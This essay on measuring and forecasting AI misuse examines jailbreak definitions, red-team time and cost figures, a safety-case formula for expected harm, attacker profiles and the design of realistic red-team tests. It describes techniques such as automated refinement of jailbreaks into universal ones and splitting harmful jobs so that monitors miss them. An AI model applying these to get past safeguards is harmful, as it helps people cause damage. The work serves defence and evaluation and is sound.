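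Neither result has been tested much against people who want to do harm. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the shutdown, so the absence of a known serious attack in June means little. Attackers had longer to try after its return, but little is publicly known about what they did. The best public example is still the AI lab Zhipu's switch to weaker models, but Zhipu wanted to copy Fable 5's abilities, not break into anything.

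### What counts as a failure?

Most of the argument over Fable 5 was about definitions, so more testing wouldn't have settled it. Pliny counted sensitive information that the model had first declined to give. Anthropic counted only serious help that got past the classifiers. The government seems to have treated the bypass itself as the danger, at least until someone could show how far it went.

Counts of working jailbreaks vary for the same reason. 0DIN, which pays people for jailbreaks, announced that eleven of those it had collected worked on Fable 5 on the first day. It called eleven a minimum because the shutdown ended its testing. Anthropic's unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers about hacking. Both results could be right if 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on subjects that the new classifiers don't cover, or produced answers that the partner wouldn't have called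 harmful. 0DIN also sells protection against jailbreaks, so it benefits from a high count, while Anthropic benefits from a low one.

A broad definition that counts even harmless jailbreaks is useful to the people who maintain a safeguard, because such a jailbreak can show them where the classifier is weak before anyone uses the same technique for something worse. A government deciding whether to withdraw a model needs a narrower definition. Almost every model has some jailbreak, so the broad definition would justify withdrawing almost all of them. The Amazon report was a good reason to improve a classifier, but the evidence published since suggests that it didn't give a strong reason to shut down a service.

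A company can also mark a jailbreak as fixed when it still works. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, a researcher working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked his reports as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, he tried one of them again, and the same prompts still worked. He says the company didn't answer him. This is one researcher's account, and it concerns subjects such as drugs and nuclear material, so it isn't evidence about Fable 5's hacking classifier. If he is right, the problem is serious even if the answers gave little help to an attacker, because the company had the exact prompts and could have run them again before closing the report.

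Companies are now trying to agree on how to describe such findings. Anthropic invited criticism of its draft and opened a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

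With a shared scale, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have used the same terms in June, but they could still have disagreed about the score. Someone has to choose which other tools to compare the jailbroken model with, and how many tasks to try before concluding that it adds nothing. If the company that sells the model makes those choices alone, a government has little reason to accept a score of zero.

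## How can hours of expert testing be turned into a forecast of misuse?

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much misuse to expect, but red-teamers can only measure how long they take to get past its safeguards. Much of the public data on these times comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tried to break.

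An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to comply with requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It says nobody should read the report as a forecast.

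### What the hours vary with

The times vary with the subject and the company as well as with the model's age. The first row below comes from the institute's report. The others are rounded figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025).

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, on two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
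| Other harmful subjects and biological misuse, on one model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold gap seems to come from one measured time for each model. If luck plays a large part in how long a search takes, the second of two equally strong systems would take at least 40 times as long to break about one time in 41. The second system was probably harder to break, but it could easily have been five times harder or several hundred times harder.

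The gap is also a poor guide to the next model. In a public contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute found that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards, which can change from one release to the next.

Newer figures are mostly about hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the security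 company Penligent says OpenAI's documentation reports universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before launch, some developed within hours. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology, but he didn't say whether those subjects included hacking.

Human hours may also become a worse measure of difficulty, because automated attack research can reduce the human time required. The UK AI Security Institute introduced one such technique in February 2026.

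Some recent tests report rates rather than hours. In November 2026 Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 49 on the second. Against OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. We can't convert any of these rates into hours without knowing how many different ideas an attacker can try in an hour.

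In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that $58 of automated attacks was enough to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 across every subject tested, and $24 for hacking alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

Cost per jailbreak can mislead in the same way as hours per jailbreak. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and that many of those found may be small variations on each other. If $30,000 of testing produces 500 jailbreaks, the average cost is $60 each. But if all 500 are versions of one idea found near the end, the first one cost nearly $30,000. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one.

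Grading errors can also have a large effect. In FAR.AI's comparison with human graders, its automatic grader missed 21 of 85 successful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the requests. If the grader missed successful answers at random, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 68% and wouldn't count as universal.

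### The example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could use hours of expert testing to estimate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

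The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get answers in any order they like, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The curve is more informative than the time to a first success, because the tenth answer may take much longer than the first, or hardly any time if the tester has found a universal jailbreak.

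Developers need to test bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for methods that testers can't legally use. For example, if a tester works for 20 hours and would have been banned 15 times, and replacing an account takes four hours, the developer records 80 hours (20 + 15 × 4).

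The test also has to account for retraining. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the first update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day because the rest of the project takes time. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several versions of one and give each to a different tester to get more evidence about how well retraining works.

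The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them to estimate *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would make *Q* useful requests a day. They would finish *r* requests after *r*/*Q* days. The safeguards delay them by *E*(*r*), and the model assumes that they are then just as likely to succeed as they would have been earlier without safeguards:

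*p*(guarded, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, at time *r*/*Q*)

At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 that they would otherwise have had on day 20. A novice willing to spend only 40 days would give up before reaching that point.

The last step is to calculate expected harm:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

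Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over these people. The developer calculates this harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the assistant's uplift.

In the invented case below, attackers make 20 attempts a year, of which 15 last 30 days and five last 60. Safeguards double the time everything takes, so an attacker gets as much done in 60 days with the guarded model as in 30 with the unguarded one.

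| | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a 30-day attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a 60-day attempt succeeds | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.065 | 0.70 | 0.175 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.635 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.11, so the safeguards remove about 83% of the uplift. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the remaining uplift causes $110 million of damage a year on average, which the developer can compare with the most damage it considers acceptable.

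When safeguards are very strong, the formula can give a negative uplift, which would mean that releasing the model made everyone safer. This happens because someone who spends all their time trying to get past a classifier makes no progress, so their calculated chance of success can fall below that of a person with no assistant. But an attacker can give up on the model and go back to other tools, so a cautious developer would never let the estimated chance of success with the guarded model fall below the estimate for no assistant.

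Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards that fail after release. The developer keeps testing, and if the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, because attempts were slow and most were still at an early stage. The result doesn't apply to harms that need only a few answers or a few days, which they leave to future work. They call the whole thing a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

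Uplift studies could replace some of the guesses about *p*(*t*). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should focus on such studies. The UK AI Security Institute has measured uplift for one step, writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure. Novices using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of success (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with novices who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with models would have.

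The developer also has to repeat these estimates for each new model. OpenAI's safety documentation, *GPT-5.6*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 tries, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Even if both models took six hours to jailbreak, the expected harm from GPT-5.6 Sol would be higher.

### A thousand would-be attackers

The number of people who get through depends on how testers' hours compare with the time that attackers are willing to spend. Imagine 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 900 try for one hour, 90 for ten hours and 10 for 100 hours. Suppose that each of them finds a way past the classifier at a constant rate, with an average time of *m* hours. The time to success then has an exponential distribution, and the chance of succeeding within *t* hours is

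1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

The table shows the expected number of successes.

| Average time to success | The 900 (1 hour) | The 90 (10 hours) | The 10 (100 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 898 | 90 | 10 | 998 |
| 7 hours | 120 | 68 | 10 | 198 |
| 280 hours | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 hours, if the ten try for 1,000 hours each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

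The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change from minutes to hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". In this population, that change would reduce the number of successful attackers only about five-fold, from 998 to 198, because most people can spare an hour and some get lucky. Another 40-fold increase, to 280 hours, would cut the number by a much larger factor, to about nine.

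When *m* is 1,000 hours, the three groups contribute almost equally to the number of successes. When success is rare, that number is roughly the total hours divided by *m*. The 900 people who try for an hour each put in 900 hours, the 90 who try for ten hours each also put in 900, and the ten who try for 100 hours each put in 1,000. If those ten instead persist for 1,000 hours each, they account for more than three quarters of the successes.

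A forecaster therefore needs to know most about the most persistent attackers, who are the hardest to study. A random survey of 100 attackers from this population would include, on average, only one of the ten most persistent, and more than a third of such surveys would include none. A forecaster relying on one of those surveys might conclude that nobody tries for longer than ten hours.

### Do experts' hours convert into attackers' hours?

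Even if attackers were as good as the institute's experts, one test wouldn't be enough to estimate *m* precisely. If times to success are exponentially distributed, a single success after seven hours is consistent with an average between about 2 and 280 hours (95% interval). The 1,000 attackers above would have about 470 successes if the average were 2 hours and about nine if it were 280. Repeated tests by different people would narrow the range.

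Attackers will also differ from the experts. If they take ten times as long on average, *m* rises from 7 hours to 70 and the expected number of successes falls from 198 to about 32. The factor of ten is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. The seven hours also exclude the two years Davies's team had spent working on jailbreaks with most of the leading companies. A newcomer would have to gain that experience first or get it from someone else.

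The exponential assumption matters most for people who give up quickly, because it gives an attacker the same chance of success in the first hour as in any other. If every attacker needed exactly seven hours, all 900 of the one-hour attackers would fail and the total would be 100, about half the exponential estimate. If everyone needed exactly 1,000 hours, the total would be zero, or ten if the most persistent group carried on for that long. Real searches probably fall between a constant chance and a fixed time, since a few people get lucky early but most need time to learn how a system reacts.

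Clymer and colleagues require testers who are on average more skilled than novices, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for succeeding. Testers therefore probably need less time than novices would, and the method doesn't depend on an exact conversion between the two. Contractors get a wage and a bonus, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. But money may not make testers as persistent as a wish to do harm would. A three-month contract also can't show what someone would achieve in a year, and extending the curve to a year assumes that nothing new happens in the last nine months.

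The restriction to novices, which would exclude the weapons engineers in Yemen, is a bigger gap. The safety case has to show that no other kind of attacker could use the assistant to raise the risk above the limit, and it relies on expert judgement to do so. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A company with such a model would need a separate estimate for skilled scientists, who are fewer but start much closer to success.

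### What if one success is shared?

The calculation above assumes that the 1,000 attackers never talk to each other. Together they spend 2,800 hours, so if a success takes 1,000 hours on average, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − e^(−2.8), or about 94%.

Suppose each successful attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of posting the method online. There is then about a 24% chance that somebody posts it. If all 1,000 attackers can use the method once it's public, the expected number with a working jailbreak rises from about 3 to about 240. If the company fixes the weakness before nine in ten of them can use the method, the expected number is still around 25. Misjudging how likely attackers are to share can therefore distort the forecast far more than misjudging their skill.

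The institute's own figures show the same effect. Its testers needed only ten minutes for the older model because someone had already published a working attack. Some of FAR.AI's successful attacks on other models also used components from public forums and code repositories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says a person could find these components in about fifteen minutes.

Clymer and colleagues allow for sharing in three ways. After release, testers may search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and they get as much money to buy one as a novice would have. The developer also runs a bounty, and buys jailbreaks from black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Finally, the simulated collapse of the safeguards shows how much time there would be to react. But the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. A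 widely advertised one might attract people who would never have started, and the three-month estimate would then be too long.

### How many attackers are there?

Expected harm is proportional to *a*, the number of attempts a year, so a tenfold error in *a* produces a tenfold error in the forecast. Clymer and colleagues leave experts to estimate this number. For common crimes, companies have a starting point, such as the 832 hacking accounts Anthropic banned. For attempts to build a biological weapon, there may be so few known cases that two reasonable experts could differ by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold difference would change the forecast about twice as much as the 40-fold rise in testers' hours did in the example above.

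The number of attempts per year probably depends on the assistant as well. Clymer and colleagues assume it is fixed and treat time as the only thing the assistant changes. But a model that makes a project look feasible could persuade more people to begin. It could also keep them working longer, since someone who gets useful answers in the first week has a reason to continue. Both effects would make the true uplift larger than the calculated one.

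The forecast also depends on other companies' models. An attacker who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 has little reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5 unless only Fable 5 can do the job. Fable 5's developer may then see few serious attempts and correctly forecast little harm from its own model, while the same people do damage with other models. The baseline matters here, as it does on Anthropic's severity scale. If the "no assistant" case includes rivals' badly guarded models, each company's uplift looks small.

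Even a good forecast will go out of date as freely downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that they are four to eight months behind. Once a downloadable model has a given ability, users can remove its refusal training and switch off any classifier. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. On that view, a company should forecast how much harm its safeguards delay as well as how much they prevent.

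### Could anyone check the forecast?

Counting disasters isn't a workable way to check the forecast. In the invented safety case, the guarded assistant leaves 0.175 expected successes a year. If the true rate were ten times as high, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of a year without any. By the same reasoning as for an empty bounty, it would take about 17 years without a success to rule out a rate above 0.175 a year, and the model would be retired long before then.

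The intermediate steps are easier to test. A company that expects three people in 1,000 to get through its classifier can review stored conversations and count how many did. If it finds 20, the forecast was too low, and if its review detects only a quarter of bypasses, the real number is nearer 80. The company can also measure how long people keep trying after their first block, which is what the population example most needed. To do this, it would have to link accounts belonging to the same person. Otherwise, one attacker who spends 100 hours across 20 accounts would look like 20 attackers who each gave up after five hours.

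Comparing subjects on the same model would be a more demanding test. Davies's times were about five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harmful subjects. If would-be attackers' persistence varied as in the example, about 25% would get through on biology and nearly all on the other subjects. If a company found similar success rates for both, either the experts' hours were a poor guide or people who ask about biology are much more persistent. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because a company with weak safeguards may also search less carefully for misuse and so report less of it.

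Fraud and malware provide enough cases to check a whole forecast, from testers' hours to damage. A company could record how many bypasses it expects in the first three months after a release, with a range, and later publish the actual count. After several releases, it would know whether its ranges were too narrow and whether its method for estimating criminals' success from experts' results was roughly right. That method might still fail for weapons, because someone committed to an attack may keep trying long after a fraudster would have stopped for lack of profit.

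## What should a test reproduce about real attackers?

CSET uses the example of a bank to show that a red team's threat model determines what its results mean. A bank that worries about burglars can hire people to try to break in, and give them lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about a smooth talker persuading a clerk to open the vault, it should give them staff files. If the testers with lockpicks fail, the bank has learned little about whether a smooth talker would succeed. Similarly, hours of jailbreaking help predict misuse only if the testers had roughly the aims, resources and choices of the attackers they stand in for.

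### Who is the attacker?

AI companies often describe attackers vaguely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers and quoted every description of an attacker who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four policies contained no such description. OpenAI's used labels such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers". The start-up Magic was much more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. With that much detail, which labels lack, testers can work out how long to keep trying and how much to spend.

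*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US agency NIST, recommends writing a threat profile before training a model. The profile covers who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. Testers who work from this profile have a different goal from those in a bounty. For example, an extortionist wants a company's files, so a forbidden answer is useful only if it helps to get them.

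Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI models, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Five of these have five levels and the other has four, which makes 12,500 possible attackers. A company can test only a handful of them, but it can at least use the full grid to see which ones it left out.

Two of Zhang's examples show why skill with models and knowledge of the subject need separate settings. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a university laboratory for several months and has little experience with AI. The other is a gang of five who build software around AI models but know less about their targets, and want money within a week. Both are "moderately capable", but Zhang would test them differently. For the microbiologist, he would recruit scientists and have them plan a project with the model. For the gang, he would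 test whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions. Testers can also get hints about steps the attacker already knows, so that they don't fail where the attacker wouldn't need help.

Records of past attacks give a rough check on how much time and money a test should assume attackers have. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case has less than $30,000 and works for more than two weeks. According to Zhang's sources, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe cost under $50,000 in today's money, although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making sarin. The two-week minimum is more doubtful. Of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, one in five took ten days or less to plan. Most of those plots were probably simpler than a biological attack, so two weeks may be a reasonable minimum for biological attacks but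 much too long for other kinds of harm.

### Testing the whole service

A classifier is only one part of what an attacker faces. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Scale AI distinguish between a model, a product built on it, and a system, which includes the monitoring, staff and users around the product. They want red teams to test each product against its own safety rules. A tool for novelists and a mathematics tutor for children can use the same model and still need different rules.

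They also want tests to use long conversations, because models trained to resist attacks in a single message remain vulnerable to attacks spread over several. And they consider unlimited queries unrealistic when the operator can update the model or ban the user. (Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it, so a realistic test of such a model has to allow that.)

To test the monitoring, the organiser should hide the testers' accounts among ordinary traffic. If reviewers know that every account they see belongs to a tester, they will take every alert seriously, whereas on a real service most alerts may be false.

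The timing of an alert also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on records of AI agents, including harmful jobs split into smaller tasks. On the split jobs, the monitors' first flag fell within the harmful part of the record in only 33–50% of harmful records. The monitors also flagged cases in which the agent had refused. A test that only counted flagged accounts would count those alerts as successes, along with alerts that came too late to prevent anything.

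Testers also need to be free to give up on getting past the classifier and try another tool, as attackers are. If the organiser pays testers for completing the task with any permitted tool, they will switch when switching is easier, and the organiser can measure how often they switch and what they lose by switching.

### A safe task, and people to judge it

Testers can't carry out the real crime, so they need a stand-in. NIST suggests, for example, making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one, or carrying out a single difficult step of a longer procedure. For tests of safeguards, NIST recommends that the stand-in be at least as easy as the real task. If capable testers fail at an easier task, attackers with the same resources would probably fail at the real one, but failure at a harder task doesn't support that conclusion.

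Experts then have to judge how far each tester got. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, most of which could run tests directly. More than half used AI models to judge the answers, and none explicitly provided for scoring by people. An AI judge is much cheaper but easier to fool, as the keyword-filled answers in Anthropic's first bounty showed. Experts could at least check a sample of the AI judge's scores.

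The share of attempted jailbreaks that succeed is a poor measure of progress. Wang, Knight and colleagues point out that a red team with one very effective jailbreak can report a 100% success rate if it stops there, or 1% if it also tries 99 that fail, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing a budget in advance and measuring how far they get before it runs out.

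### Where the proposals differ

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can be used for a particular harm, performance is how well it does compared with other methods, and observed use is whether people use it that way. Most jailbreak bounties test plausibility, because one success is enough to show it. Studies that compare novices with and without a model test performance, and companies' misuse reports document observed use. Goldstein and Sastry also choose what to test next based on observed use.

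Security engineers already have several ways to describe attackers. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides a break-in into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the goal. MITRE ATT&CK lists techniques seen in real incidents, which red teams use to imitate known groups. Zhang objects that both describe what attackers have already done, which is less useful for harms that nobody has yet committed. He prefers to start from attackers' resources, as the research organisation RAND does in its five levels of attacker. RAND's second level includes one competent person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A test can combine the two approaches, using resources to define the attacker and the stages of a break-in to measure progress.

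For Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, realism depends on how natural a prompt looks and how much computing it took to produce. They counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. From these counts they estimated the probability *p* of each token given the one before it, and calculated the perplexity of a short passage with *n* pairs:

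perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If each token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the last, the perplexity would be 100. Unnatural text scores much higher, and the researchers set a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. They also counted the arithmetic operations behind each attack to compare fast and slow methods given the same amount of computation.

This is a fair way to compare automated attacks, but it covers only single messages, which Wang, Knight and colleagues consider the wrong priority. It also leaves out bans, even though a natural-looking prompt can still get its author's account banned.

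In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they considered, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular retests, and then argue that all this is enough. It distinguishes safeguards that block harmful requests from those that control who gets access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. It also recommends having outsiders gather or review the evidence.

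NIST gives more detailed advice for testers who have less time, money or skill than the attacker. The organiser can give them extra access or divide a hard task into easier pieces. Wang, Knight and colleagues expect some difference between testers and attackers to remain whatever the organiser does, and want researchers to discuss it alongside the result. Both recommendations are sensible, but extra help makes it harder to predict from the result how attackers without that help would perform.

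### The case for testing against the worst

A realistic test can be out of date by the time it is finished. Among accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking, requests shifted noticeably within a year from preparing malware towards working inside networks. A test based on the first half of that year would have given too little weight to the work inside networks that came later. Past incidents also involve models that companies have since replaced. For a harm as serious as a biological attack, learning what to test from incidents would mean waiting for the kind of attack that the test is meant to help prevent.

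Worst-case testing gives testers every advantage, including some that real attackers may not have yet, so testers don't have to guess what attackers will do next. Anthropic says that giving government testers deeper access led to more sophisticated findings. The testers built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal. A criminal might not be able to build such a system today, but could buy or copy one later.

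Even a test with realistic limits on attacks can make a model look safer than it is if the testers don't try hard enough within those limits. An early abstract of *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko and colleagues, reported that even the best attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate under its limits. In the final paper, the strongest attack averaged 82% across ten models, compared with 89% without the limit on unnatural text. The researchers had improved how they adapted the attacks, so the earlier figure probably reflected their effort more than the models' strength.

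In worst-case testing, the attacker nearly always wins. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tried to break, so we can't tell a good safeguard from a bad one just by whether it can be broken. Wang, Knight and colleagues note that image recognition researchers still haven't solved even a simple worst-case problem after more than ten years.

Researchers' worst case may also leave out common attacks. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a conference talk, accepts that studying the strongest possible attacker is worthwhile but argues that it takes up too much of the research. Meanwhile, researchers have mostly ignored attacks that unfold over a conversation, which are very common. A model could therefore resist the most advanced mathematical attack on a single message and still fail against a persistent user.

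### Using one to correct the other

A company can combine the two by starting with the strongest testers and taking away one advantage at a time. Suppose experts with classifier scores and unlimited accounts need 10 hours to find a bypass. Without the scores they need 30 hours, and once the company also bans accounts they need 120. Hiding the scores multiplies the time by three, and banning accounts multiplies it by four. If the company later learns that criminals have found a cheap supply of accounts, it can lower its estimate from 120 hours to 30 without waiting for a new test. These factors will vary somewhat between attackers, but they are a better starting point than a guess.

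This also helps a company set what NIST calls a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk the company estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in the real world, where attackers may keep learning how to get past the safeguards. NIST recommends a larger margin for severe or uncertain harms but doesn't say how large. A company could set the margin by estimating which advantages attackers are likely to gain before its next test and how much risk each would add.

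When experts with full access discover a bypass, the company can also give it to ordinary testers to try under realistic conditions. If the testers can't use it, the bypass depends on skills that few attackers have. Otherwise, the safeguard depends on nobody publishing the method.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a programming agent with a classifier for hacking requests. All the figures below are invented.

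The company chooses a three-person extortion group as the attacker, slightly smaller than Zhang's gang. Its members are good at building software around AI models and know the basics of security, but couldn't plan a break-in at a well-defended company by themselves. They want to copy confidential files and demand money for them.

For the task, specialists build a sealed network for a fictional company and put a marked file on it. They divide the route to the file into ten milestones and check that reaching the file is no harder than a typical real break-in.

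After a day of practice, each team has a week, or 120 working hours shared among its members. It also gets a notional $50,000 to spend at prices set by the organiser. A replacement account costs $50 and takes two hours to get, and a jailbreak from the company's own collection costs $5,000. Teams receive 1% of their unspent budget in real money, which gives them some reason to spend carefully. The prize for reaching the file is much larger.

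The company randomly assigns 120 teams to three equal groups. The first has only tools other than the new model, including freely downloadable models. The second has those tools and the new model without safeguards, inside a secure facility. The third has those tools and the new model as customers will get it, through accounts mixed in with ordinary traffic. Staff monitor those accounts and ban them when they normally would, and they retrain the classifier overnight if they find a new attack.

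Experts record the milestones each team reached, without knowing which group the team belonged to. The organiser also records the hours spent on each tool, the accounts lost, the milestone reached before the first ban, and when anyone gave up.

The company sets the criteria for failure before the test. The classifier fails if the results cannot rule out that the guarded model provides more than half of the uplift that the unguarded model does. It also fails if any team reaches the file with the guarded model's help before staff have banned one of that team's accounts.

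| Tools available | Average progress | Uplift over other tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools only | 30% | – |
| Other tools and the unguarded model | 70% | 40 points (29 to 51) |
| Other tools and the guarded model | 36% | 6 points (−5 to 17) |

The intervals assume that teams' progress has a standard deviation *s* of 25 percentage points. With *n* teams in each group, the margin on either side of the difference is

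1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

For 40 teams that is about 11 points. Half of the unguarded uplift is 20 points and the interval for the guarded model stops at 17, so the classifier passes the first condition. If the third group had averaged 41%, the interval would have run from 0 to 22 and the classifier would have failed. With only ten teams in each group, it would have failed even at 36%, because the interval would have reached 28. This makes the company pay for uncertainty, so it has no incentive to run a small test. (The calculation treats the teams as independent, which isn't quite right if one team's attack leads to an update that blocks another's.)

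If no team meets the second condition either, the true rate for groups like these could still be as high as about 7%, by the same arithmetic as for an empty bounty.

The company then lets five experts with full access look for a bypass, and gives what they find to 40 new teams. These teams average 60%, so they gain 30 of the possible 40 points, and the fastest reaches the file in two days. The company therefore has to show that it would notice and close a published bypass in less than two days. If it needs three, it should delay the release or limit who can use the agent.

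Wages for the first 120 teams would be about $1.1 million at $75 an hour. That is much more than a typical bounty, but Zhang argues that cheap tests may underestimate well-funded attackers. A smaller company could drop the unguarded group and use an existing study of a similar model instead, but the comparison would be less reliable.

### Does the test predict anything?

Passing such a test shows how the testers did. To find out whether the test predicts misuse, the company has to write down its forecasts before release and compare them with what happens. NIST recommends comparing earlier risk assessments with the actual effects of similar models, where that information is available. Zhang suggests a public registry that records attacker profiles before the results are known, much as economists register their plans for experiments. The registry could also hold the companies' forecasts.

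A correct forecast doesn't prove that the test was useful, because someone who had never seen its results might have made the same one. The company could ask two groups of forecasters the same questions and show the test results to only one. One question might be whether, within six months, investigators will confirm an extortion case in which the agent gave substantial help. If a group gives the probability *p*, its penalty (known as the Brier score) is

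(*p* − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the group with the results says 20% and the other says 50%. If no such case appears, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.25. If one does, they are 0.64 and 0.25, and the test has made the forecast worse. A single question proves little, but a company that asks five questions about each of four releases would have twenty comparisons. If the group with the results does no better over those twenty, there would be little evidence that the test helps with prediction.

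The forecast has to be about the version the company releases. If a test reveals a weakness and the company fixes it, a prediction made before the fix will look wrong even though the test worked.

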